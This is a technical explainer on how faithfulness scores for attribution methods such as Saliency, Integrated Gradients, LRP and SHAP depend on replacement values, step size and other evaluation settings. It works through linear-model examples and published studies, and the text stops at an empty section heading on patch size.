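# How attribution faithfulness scores depend on seeds, datasets and evaluation settings

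## What is a faithfulness score, and what has to be chosen to compute one?

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its importance to a model's prediction. These parts, called features, are pixels or small squares of pixels (patches) in a photograph, and words or pieces of words (tokens) in a text. People use these methods mostly on neural networks. It is hard to tell from a network's millions of learned parameters why it labeled a particular photograph "cow", but a heatmap of the numbers over the image can sometimes show why. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a network found a cow in a picture of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

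There are dozens of attribution methods, and they order the same features differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median agreement between two methods' orderings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A faithfulness score is meant to measure how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on, which helps researchers decide which attributions to believe. They usually compute it by removing features and observing how the output changes. These scores are still the normal way to compare a new method with its rivals, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026). But to compute one, researchers must also choose what replaces the removed features, how much to remove at a time and when to stop, along with several less obvious settings.

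### Six attribution methods

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, say the probability of "cow", and x₁, x₂ and so on for the features.

Saliency is the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes a little. Some versions keep the sign and others take the absolute value. Gradient×Input multiplies that gradient by the feature's own value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's real and reference values. Averaging helps when the curve flattens out. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is only 0.034, although the output has risen by 0.993 from x = 0. Integrated Gradients, with x = 0 as the reference, gives the feature the full 0.993.

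Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output and splits it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input, keeping the total constant. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output when a feature is added to those already present, taken over all orders of adding them. Computing this exactly for d features takes 2^d evaluations, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate it from a sample. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses its coefficients as the attribution.

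These are different quantities, so some disagreement is only to be expected.

### Faithful, plausible, and the missing answer key

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation captures the model's actual decision process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict, and that degrees of faithfulness would be more useful.

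Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. In the same experiment, one method can score higher on plausibility and another on faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. On movie reviews, the network's attention weights (the weights with which it mixes information from different tokens) matched the human markings better than LIME did, 0.417 against 0.280. But removing LIME's top tokens reduced the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention's top tokens.

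So human markings cannot serve as the answer key, and usually nothing else can either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying VXAI* that a true answer would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the attribution was meant to supply. Inspecting the heatmap doesn't solve this problem. If a heatmap for "car" highlights the road, the method may be broken, or the network may really recognise cars by the road under them, and the heatmap would look the same in both cases. Petsiuk and colleagues use this example to argue against scoring heatmaps by a box drawn around the car, since such a score would penalise a heatmap that correctly highlighted the road.

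Researchers can sometimes build a test case where they know which inputs the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a giveaway word in the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This check isn't possible for an ordinary model on ordinary data. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) conclude in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that without right answers, nobody can tune the settings of a faithfulness score by seeing which settings bring it closest to those answers.

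### The recipe, step by step

Researchers instead test the model's behaviour. If the model relied on a feature, destroying that feature should change the output, and a good attribution should have ranked it highly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general procedure for images, and most later scores follow the same five steps.

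The evaluator first ranks the features by their attribution, then usually removes them from the most relevant down (MoRF). Some studies also remove them from the least relevant up (LeRF), in which case a good attribution should keep the output from falling for as long as possible. Normalising the attributions by dividing them all by the same positive number does not change the ranking, but taking absolute values does. It moves a strongly negative feature, which is evidence against the class, from the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

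The next choice is how to group features for removal. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and removing them one at a time would require that many runs of the model for each image and each method. Evaluators therefore remove features in groups, and they have to choose two sizes. Patch size is the number of neighbouring features treated as one unit, and step size is how much of the input is removed between two measurements. Samek and colleagues removed squares and measured after each one, so their patch and step sizes were the same. The algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues removes the next N pixels in the ranking, wherever they are in the image, so its patch size is one pixel and its step size is N pixels.

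Then the evaluator replaces the groups one after another. An image classifier expects a value at every pixel, so something has to go into the gap, and that something is the replacement value: black, the mean colour, blur, noise, or for text a mask token. None of these is obviously neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, and for that reason they restore pixels to a blurred copy of the image instead. When deleting, they use a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. There is also a more general worry. A half-blackened photograph is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall because the image is strange and not because an important feature has gone. (Some researchers retrain the model on the damaged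 images to deal with this, which yields a different kind of score.)

After each replacement, the evaluator runs the model and records its output. The perturbation curve plots these outputs against the share of features removed. The evaluator also has to choose which output to record. Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability of the predicted class. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) defines its scores on the logit, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability. *Learn to Rank* also tracks accuracy over the whole set of images. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the probability that the prediction flips to another class, measured over 20 steps of 5% of the tokens each. With this measure a high Deletion score is good, whereas with class probabilities a low one is good.

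Finally, the evaluator reduces the curve to one number, and this is where the named scores differ.

### From curve to number

Suppose there are n groups. Let Dₖ be the input with the k top-ranked groups replaced, and Iₖ the fully replaced input with the k top-ranked groups put back. D₀ is then the intact input and I₀ the empty one. In their simplest form the two most common scores are averages:

Deletion = [f(D₀) + f(D₁) + … + f(Dₙ)] / (n + 1)

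Insertion = [f(I₀) + f(I₁) + … + f(Iₙ)] / (n + 1)

Deletion and Insertion scores both approximate the area under the curve. A good attribution makes the output drop early under Deletion and recover early under Insertion, so Deletion should be low and Insertion high. Using ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report Deletion scores of 0.1076 for their own method, RISE, 0.1217 for LIME and 0.1232 for Grad-CAM. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by how well the prediction survives it, while Grad-CAM is a gradient method that works on the network's last convolutional layer. The gap between LIME and Grad-CAM is only 0.0015, so a small disturbance could close it.

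Samek and colleagues use the area *over* the curve, abbreviated AOPC, which is the average drop from the starting output:

AOPC = average of f(D₀) − f(Dₖ) over k = 0, 1, …, n

This score equals f(x) − Deletion. Since f(x) does not depend on the attribution method, the two scores rank methods identically when all other settings match.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues define a pair of scores on a chosen set r of top-ranked tokens:

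comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should weaken the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone should be nearly enough to support it. Each score uses a single point on a perturbation curve, Deletion for comprehensiveness and Insertion for sufficiency, so someone must choose how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues set that number to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. They also offer an aggregate version that averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

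For a correlation score, the evaluator sums the attributions within each group, measures how the output changes when that group is removed, and correlates the sums with the changes instead of computing an area. This score depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order, so a nonlinear rescaling that preserves the order can change it without changing the Deletion score.

Four studies show how differently people fill in the recipe. The column for Wickstrøm and colleagues gives their starting setting for ImageNet.

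| Choice | Samek and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues | DeYoung and colleagues (aggregate version) | Wickstrøm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | 9×9 square | pixel | token | pixel |
| Replacement value | uniform noise, 10 repeats | zero for Deletion, blur for Insertion | none, token taken out | uniform noise |
| Step size | one square, 0.157% of the image | N pixels | unequal steps, from the top 1% upwards | 224 pixels, about 0.45% of the image |
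| Stopping point | 100 squares, 15.7% of the image | whole image | 50% of the tokens | whole image |
| Aggregation | average drop | area under the curve | average drop | area under the curve |

Computing a score also requires choosing the images, the model and the training seed, which is the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Samek and colleagues averaged over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two perturbation settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues used only 100 images from ImageNet, because large images take more computation to process. Samek and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues both used networks that other people had trained, so each network in their experiments represents a single training run.

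A score is also hard to interpret on its own. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran a control that ranked tokens at random, and averaged its comprehensiveness over ten orderings. On the movie reviews the control scored 0.058, and all three attribution methods beat it, with attention at 0.129, gradients at 0.142 and LIME at 0.187.

### Settings of the score and settings of the method

Wickstrøm and colleagues write a faithfulness score as a function F(f, x, e, a, b, c). The model f, the input x and the attribution e are given, while a, b and c are evaluation settings, such as the replacement value or the step size. The attribution method also has settings, which are chosen before the evaluation begins. Integrated Gradients needs a reference input and a number of points along the line between it and the actual input, typically 20 to 300. Petsiuk and colleagues computed attributions with 4,000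 random masks for one network and 8,000 for another. LRP has a constant that keeps its divisions stable, and Samek and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 100.

These settings can change the attribution greatly. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model is f = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are valid. In the second case, x₁ already has its final value at the reference, so only x₂ changes.

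A change like that alters the heatmap itself, so the score may reasonably change too. Changing the replacement value or step size alters only the measurement and leaves the heatmap as it was. A new training seed alters the model and usually the heatmap as well. These cases are harder to tell apart in the literature than they need to be, because papers use "baseline" for the reference input of Integrated Gradients, the replacement value in the evaluation, or the random ordering used as a control.

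### A model with two features

For example, the function f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for the input (0.4, 0.9). Saliency uses the gradient, (2, 1), and ranks x₁ first. Gradient×Input gives (0.8, 0.9) and ranks x₂ first. To compute a faithfulness score, we then set one feature at a time to zero until both are removed.

| Order | Intact | One feature removed | Both removed | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
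| Saliency (x₁ first) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.867 |
| Gradient×Input (x₂ first) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.833 |

Lower is better, so Gradient×Input has the better score. It also has the better score on Insertion, where higher is better. Its Insertion curve (0, 0.9, 1.7) averages 0.867, while Saliency's (0, 0.8, 1.7) averages 0.833.

The scores also depend on how the area under the curve is calculated. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives Deletion scores of 0.875 and 0.825. Picard and colleagues define Deletion as a sum that begins after the first removal, which would give 0.9 and 0.8. The same method wins under all three conventions here, but a Deletion score copied from one paper into another's table could easily be off by more than the gap between the two methods.

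Gradient×Input wins here because it ranks features by their contribution to the output. A feature removed first is missing from every later measurement, so its contribution is subtracted the most times. The curve is therefore lowest when features are removed in order from largest contribution to smallest. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models with any number of features and a replacement value of zero, the best possible order for Deletion is the order of weight times input. On a linear model, Gradient×Input gives this order, as do Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE, and occlusion (blanking out a feature and noting the drop).

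The saliency ranking is still defensible, because a one-unit change in x₁ moves the output twice as much as a one-unit change in x₂. But setting a feature to zero removes its whole contribution, and at this input x₂ was contributing slightly more. So even for a model this simple, "which feature mattered more?" has two defensible answers. Ranking x₂ first scores better here because the replacement value is zero, and another value can reverse that result.

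### When the order changes

In a ranking reversal, method A beats method B under one setting and loses to it under another. Wickstrøm and colleagues found one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a score where lower is better. With uniform noise as the replacement value, Saliency scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19. With blur, LRP moved from last place to first with 19.31, ahead of Saliency at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87. The digits, network and heatmaps were the same in both cases.

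A reader who wants the most faithful method will pick the same one if a new setting adds the same amount to every method's score, but a different one if the setting reverses the methods' ranking. Without ground truth, the reader cannot tell from the scores alone which pick was right.

To measure how far two rankings agree, researchers use a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Kendall's coefficient goes through all pairs of methods, counts those that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts those that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's coefficient works from the difference d between a method's two ranks. For n methods without ties it is

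1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For the MNIST example, Kendall's coefficient is −0.33 and Spearman's is −0.5. Both coefficients are crude with only three methods, because swapping a single pair changes them a lot.

For longer lists, a rank correlation may not show whether the best method has changed. If two rankings of five methods differ only in the order of the top two, Kendall's coefficient is 0.8 and Spearman's is 0.9, which most people would read as strong agreement. Swapping the bottom two instead gives the same values, although it leaves the best method unchanged.

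## Does the replacement value decide which attribution method wins?

On the MNIST digits, switching the replacement value from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. A linear model is simple enough to show step by step how this can happen.

### Why the best removal order depends on the replacement

Take a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and suppose the evaluator replaces feature i with the value cᵢ. The output then falls by

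dᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)

regardless of what has happened to the other features. Each drop carries over into every later measurement. Writing d₍₁₎ for the drop from the feature removed first, this gives

Deletion = f(x) − [n·d₍₁₎ + (n − 1)·d₍₂₎ + … + 1·d₍ₙ₎] / (n + 1)

The best order still runs from the largest drop to the smallest, but each drop dᵢ depends on the replacement value cᵢ, so the best order does too. When cᵢ = 0, the best order ranks features by weight times input, which is why Gradient×Input won the two-feature example.

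We can keep the same model, f = 2x₁ + x₂, and input, (0.4, 0.9), but replace removed features with 0.1 and 0.5 instead of zero. These values could be the features' averages in the training data. Removing x₁ then lowers the output by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and removing x₂ lowers it by 0.4. In the Saliency order, the outputs are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.7, with a mean of 1.167. In the Gradient×Input order, they are 1.7, 1.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 1.233. Saliency now wins, although only the replacement values have changed.

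The two methods tie when c₂ = 2c₁ + 0.1, and Saliency wins whenever c₂ is larger than that. If both features get the same value and it lies between 0 and 1, c₂ is never large enough. So a ranking may stay the same across several replacement values just because those values are similar. Here, an evaluator who tried black, grey and white would get the same ranking each time and miss the reversal that appears when each feature gets its own average.

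The formula also shows that the drop is zero when xᵢ = cᵢ, however large the weight, so black pixels appear unimportant when the replacement value is black. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the one black sheep in a flock could therefore score badly, since replacing the sheep's pixels with black would change little.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, extend the argument beyond linear models. In any additive model, where the output is a sum of separate and possibly nonlinear terms, one per feature, the best order ranks features by the change in output that replacing each one causes. Shapley values computed against the same replacement values equal those changes, so they also give the best order. The same holds for an increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. When features interact, ordering them by Shapley value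 is not guaranteed to be best. Deep networks contain many interactions, so the linear result proves that reversals can happen but is not enough to predict which method will win on a real network.

On a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference input c gives feature i an attribution of exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). It therefore gets the best possible Deletion score whenever the evaluator's replacement value equals c, but can fall short of that score when the replacement value differs from c.

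### Adding noise, and a sign error

Picard and colleagues also consider an evaluator that removes a feature by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it, instead of setting it to zero. Their second proposition is that the best methods on a linear model are then Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

When the evaluator removes a feature by adding noise that averages ½, each removal changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's own value. The best order therefore depends only on the weights. Removing a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average, so starting with the largest weights, as Saliency does, raises the curve as early as possible and gives the highest Deletion score. Lower scores are better, so the best order is the reverse of Saliency's, with the smallest weight first. Saliency would win if the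 evaluator subtracted the noise, and all orders would tie on average if the noise averaged zero.

The two-feature model shows all of this. The table gives average values over the noise.

| What happens to a removed feature | Drop from x₁ | Drop from x₂ | Deletion, Saliency order | Deletion, Gradient×Input order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| becomes 0.1 (x₁) or 0.5 (x₂) | 0.6 | 0.4 | **1.167** | 1.233 |
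| becomes uniform noise | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.700 | **1.500** |
| gains uniform noise | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.533 | **2.367** |
| loses uniform noise | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.867** | 1.033 |

The broader conclusion of Picard and colleagues still holds despite the error, because ordering by weight, in either direction, still differs from ordering by weight times input. But because of the error, the proposition gives no reason to expect Saliency to do well under noise. Their experiments don't test the proposition either, because the noise they use overwrites the pixel, as in the second row of the table.

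### What happens in trained networks

For those experiments, Picard and colleagues computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They collected eleven replacement schemes. Five replace the removed pixels with a flat colour: zero, a random colour, the dataset's average or median colour, or the image's average colour. Two use noise, and two shuffle the pixels, across the whole image or within a small area. The last two scramble either the strength of the image's spatial frequencies or their phase, which is roughly where the light and dark bands fall.

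The Deletion ranking changed a great deal from one scheme to another. It was just as unreliable in a test with nine schemes and 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

They chart the ranks but don't give a rank correlation. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) give numbers from an older experiment in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummies (a random heatmap, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the middle of the image) on 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. They repeated the scoring with black, white and two kinds of random values as the replacement, and compared the resulting rankings.

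For Pixel Flipping, which is Deletion under another name, Kendall's coefficient between the rankings from two replacement values sometimes fell below 0.2. With twelve methods, that means at least 27 of the 66 pairs, or about four in ten, changed order. Selectivity, a version that removes 14 by 14 squares, was much more stable. Its coefficients stayed above 0.85, so at most about five pairs changed order.

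The newest study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), found less change at the top of the ranking but shows a different problem. It compared six attribution methods and a random control on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study removed patches in four ways. Three overwrite a patch with "black", "white" or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks a patch inside the network's attention computation, so nothing has to replace it. The table gives Deletion scores (lower is better) for the random control and the two methods that led under all four kinds of removal. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

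| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The leading methods swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so this is weak evidence of a reversal. I would put more weight on the first row.

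The gap between the random control and the best method is 0.176 with attention masking but only 0.009 with black patches, where one of the six methods scored slightly worse than random. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether attribution methods look useful, even when it barely changes which one scores best.

Every method may have scored around 0.35 partly because the value used for black was so extreme. Poolpol and colleagues had rescaled the scans to standard deviations from the mean and set black to −10, which is outside the range of their test images. An uninformed guess among three classes would score about 0.33, so the scores would fit a network that can no longer classify the scan almost as soon as the blackening begins. The network was also right only 57% of the time, and the result comes from one task and one architecture.

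### Why Insertion looks steadier

In a linear model, Insertion should be exactly as sensitive to the replacement value as Deletion. Putting feature i back raises the output by the same dᵢ that removing it took away. For any order of features, therefore,

Insertion + Deletion = f(x) + f(fully replaced input)

and a method that gains on one score gains equally on the other. Yet when Picard and colleagues computed Insertion on the ResNet50, over 14,000 explanations and the same eleven schemes, the ranking was much more stable than the Deletion ranking.

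Their explanation starts with where each score accumulates along the curve. At each step, they measured how far out of distribution the image was, using the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Insertion starts from the fully replaced image, and about 80% of its score accumulates while the image is still far out of distribution. For Deletion, 80% of the score accumulates in the early steps, when the image is still mostly in distribution.

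In their interpretation, Insertion favours whichever method makes an odd-looking image look ordinary in the fewest steps. Mostly the same methods do this whatever the replacement value, so the ranking barely changes. Its stability would then come from how the network handles odd images, and wouldn't show that the winning method is the most faithful. This explanation fits the measurements, but they don't prove it, because they don't show that an Insertion test on ordinary-looking images would rank the methods differently. The stability also varied between networks, with the replacement value affecting the Insertion ranking much more on the ViT than on the ResNet50.

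Stassin and colleagues show more directly that a stable score can be untrustworthy. Selectivity ranked the methods most consistently across replacement values, but on ResNet-50 it gave a good rank to the random heatmap, which contains no information about the network.

### Removing information without making the image strange

According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement should remove the information in the region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fall. None of the existing schemes they tested did both. The more effectively a scheme removed information, the further it pushed the image from the training data.

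They also gave a ResNet50V2 images that consisted only of the replacement. For most replacement schemes, the network confidently predicted some class. A plain or noisy square that looks empty to a person can therefore be evidence for a class, so a Deletion curve can reflect evidence added by the replacement as well as evidence removed from the image.

One option is to replace the removed pixels with something realistic. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five fillings: the dataset's mean colour, pieces of a random training image, a colour drawn from the image itself, a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model that generates plausible content. They removed patches in random order and measured how long the network kept predicting the original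 class. The area under the resulting curve is the random control's Deletion score, and they take a high value as a sign that the network's outputs are still reliable.

Diffusion filling scored highest. Filling with pieces of other photographs scored poorly, even though each piece is natural, because the network receives contradictory content. On a ViT, which can skip patches, diffusion filling produced a curve close to the one from skipping them, and similar internal activations. This similarity is probably the best argument for diffusion as a neutral filling.

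Blücher and colleagues also found that how neutral a replacement value is depends on the network. They compared two ResNet50s, a standard one and one trained with a newer recipe that included heavy image augmentation. The newer one kept confidently predicting the right class when mean-coloured patches covered much of the image, while the standard one did not.

Filling the removed area with realistic content can restore what the evaluator meant to remove. Picard and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, and the evaluator removes it, but a diffusion model fills the gap with snow again. The classifier's output barely changes, so the attribution gets a bad score. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the diffusion model may add more snow and strengthen the prediction. In another of their examples, one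 method selected scattered pixels and another selected coherent regions, but the repainted images had the same content, so the Deletion scores were identical.

This objection also applies to how Blücher and colleagues measure reliability. Their score is high when a network keeps predicting the original class, whether because the filling left the remaining evidence undisturbed or because it restored the missing evidence.

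Generative filling has other practical limits. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the top-ranked regions towards the classifier's second-choice class. The method covers only classes that the generator can draw, and it repaints patches because the generator handles isolated pixels poorly. It also stops at 50% of the image, since larger repaints often reach the second class just by adding another object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules out generative filling for a detector of AI-made pictures, because repainting a region with a diffusion model adds the trace that the detector is meant to find.

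Picard and colleagues propose computing an "empty" image for each network instead. They start from an image whose frequency strengths match the dataset average, and adjust only the phases until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. In symbols, they look for the phases φ that minimise

‖ g(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))) ‖²

where r holds the fixed frequency strengths, F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels, and g is the network up to its last layer. If the activations really are zero, only the last layer's constant terms are left to produce an output. The evaluator then uses pieces of this image to fill the gaps. It removed information more efficiently than the standard schemes while staying closer to the training data.

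This approach has several limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own image, and the ones they computed for nine networks look very different, so comparing networks also means comparing replacements. The near-zero activations hold for the complete image, but a Deletion test mostly uses photographs with pieces of that image pasted in, and the optimisation doesn't control the activations these produce. Finally, a better balance between the two requirements doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

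### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the choice of replacement matter less by changing the score. They ranked six attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet images under 40 settings, which combined five replacements, four patch counts and two networks. Across these settings, MoRF (most relevant patches first) produced 17 different rankings and LeRF (least relevant first) produced 23.

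In the paper's opening example, changing the filling reverses the rank of Integrated Gradients among three methods. Under MoRF, it ranks first when the filling comes from training images and last when the filling comes from a diffusion model. Under LeRF, it ranks last with training images and first with diffusion. LRP ranks ahead of Saliency in all four cases. The filling doesn't account for all of the variation across the 17 rankings, because the number of patches and the network also changed. For MoRF, the number of patches was as closely related as the filling to how much a ranking differed from the most common one.

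Their remedy relies on the link between LeRF and Insertion. Removing the least relevant patches first produces the same images as inserting the most relevant ones first, in reverse order, so the two areas are equal when the filling is the same. Let R be the random control's score. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a method can beat the control by at most R on Deletion and by at most 1 − R on Insertion. If a filling degrades the image quickly, R is small, so every Deletion score that beats the control lies in the narrow range between 0 and R, and a small disturbance can reorder the methods. Insertion then has a wider range in which to separate them. If the filling degrades the image slowly, R is large and Deletion has the wider range.

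The data bear this out. Across settings, the spread between methods had a correlation of 0.88 with R under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF. The Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) adds the two margins over the control, and R cancels:

SRG = (R − Deletion) + (Insertion − R) = Insertion − Deletion

A random order scores zero on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 whatever the filling.

With SRG, the 40 settings produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. The variance of LRP's score across the settings was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the Deletion margin and 0.0128 for the Insertion margin.

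In a final comparison with classical inpainting and 25 patches per image, Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, Saliency 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and Gradient×Input 0.05. No method can beat Gradient×Input on a linear model with zero replacement, yet it was barely better than chance with this network and inpainting. That is a good reason not to rely on linear theory to predict which method will win.

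Blücher and colleagues also tested how much a method gains from using the same filling as the evaluator. They computed Shapley values with four different fillings and scored each version under all four, once with SRG and once with the Deletion margin. The matching version came first in six of the eight comparisons and within 0.002 of first in the other two. But even Shapley values with the worst-matching filling scored 0.40 under inpainting, ahead of LRP, so a method with a large enough lead can stay ahead despite a mismatch.

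However, SRG can't in general remove the dependence on the replacement value, as the linear model shows. In that model, Insertion and Deletion add up to the same total for every method, so SRG equals that total minus twice the Deletion score and ranks methods exactly as Deletion does. In the two-feature example, Gradient×Input wins on SRG by 0.033 to −0.033 with zero replacement, but loses by −0.067 to 0.067 with replacement values (0.1, 0.5). Cancelling R removes something that every method shares but leaves the term wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), which decides the order.

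Picard and colleagues tested SRG more widely, with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes on a ResNet50V2, and found it as unstable as Deletion and Insertion. They attribute its earlier success to the choice of replacements, which they think remove little information. If they are right, the earlier test had the same problem as trying only shades of grey on the two-feature model.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The two experiments differ in their methods, images and fillings, and Picard and colleagues give no count of distinct rankings or rank correlation to compare with the 7 out of 40. Twelve methods can also be ordered in far more ways than seven methods can, so some extra disagreement was likely. SRG seems to help among the fillings tried in its paper, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it to test only one filling.

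### Should the ranking stay the same?

Much of this work assumes that a good score ranks methods the same way under every replacement value. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, by Walker, Simon and colleagues, makes this an explicit requirement called baseline invariance. Their score penalises a mismatch between the share of total attribution inserted so far and the model's response, and they report that it is 1.6 times more invariant than existing scores.

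The two-feature model is a reason not to require full invariance to the replacement value. x₂ contributes more to the output when the replacement is zero, and x₁ contributes more when it is (0.1, 0.5), so a score that gave the same ranking in both cases would be wrong in one of them.

Hama and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement should depend on the purpose of the study and on the model. They point out that the input and its replacement can both be real observations. For example, an analyst with a model of house prices could replace one house's features with another's, one at a time, to find out why the first is worth more. Comparing it with a different house would make different features important, but this wouldn't mean the result was unstable. Photographs rarely have such a natural comparison. Blacking out a feature, blurring it and painting scenery over it are different ways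 to approximate the picture without that feature, so a ranking of methods based on one of them shows which method is best only for that kind of removal.

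## How much do patch size, step size and other scoring settings matter?

After choosing a replacement value, the evaluator still has to decide how much to remove at a time, when to stop, and how to turn the outputs into a score. Changing the step size alone can reverse a ranking, even though it only controls how often the evaluator measures the model.

### A reversal from step size alone

Suppose a model outputs 10, and four features contribute 6, 2, 1 and 1 to that output. Removing a feature lowers the output by its contribution. Method A ranks them for removal in the order 6, 1, 2, 1, and method B in the order 2, 6, 1, 1.

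| Evaluator measures after | Outputs, method A | Deletion, A | Outputs, method B | Deletion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every feature | 10, 4, 3, 1, 0 | **3.6** | 10, 8, 2, 1, 0 | 4.2 |
| every second feature | 10, 3, 0 | 4.33 | 10, 2, 0 | **4.0** |

With small steps, A scores better because it ranks the largest contribution first. With steps of two, the order within each pair no longer matters. B then scores better because its first pair holds the two largest contributions, while A's holds the largest and one of the smallest. The Insertion ranking also reverses, because the Insertion and Deletion scores add up to 10 for both methods at either step size.

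The perfect order, 6, 2, 1, 1, gives the lowest possible output after any number of removals, so no other order can score better at any step size. In an additive model like this one, step size can therefore only reorder methods that rank some features wrongly. This need not hold for real networks. If two features duplicate each other, the output may fall only once both are removed, so the best pair to remove need not include the best single feature. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) define monotonicity as the property that the best set of n + 1 features always contains the best set of n. They concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models. Without it, there may be no ranking that is best at every step size.

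The number of steps limits how accurately the area under a curve can be measured. If a curve only falls, from 1 to 0, and is measured at n evenly spaced steps joined by straight lines, the error in the area is at most 1/(2n), or 0.025 for 20 steps. This is because the true area within each step lies between a rectangle as high as the first output and one as high as the second, and the straight line gives the midpoint. The error is usually smaller for real curves, and it does not affect a comparison between two methods if it is the same for both. But when two scores are as close as those of LIME and Grad-CAM in the test of Petsiuk and colleagues, a small difference in error would be enough to reverse their order. Adding images may not help, because large steps can cause an error in the same direction on every image.

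Møller and colleagues measure at random points instead. They train a network to produce attributions by optimising the area under the curve directly, and running the model at every point of every curve would take far too long. The average over randomly chosen points is correct in expectation. For a curve with d points and values between 0 and 1, they bound the chance that the average over n random points is off by more than t:

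2 · exp(−2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d))

For a 224 by 224 image and 200 random points, the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most about 4%. This guarantee is weak for one image, but if the evaluator draws new points for each image, the errors are independent and shrink when averaged over many images, unlike those of a fixed coarse grid.

### Patch size

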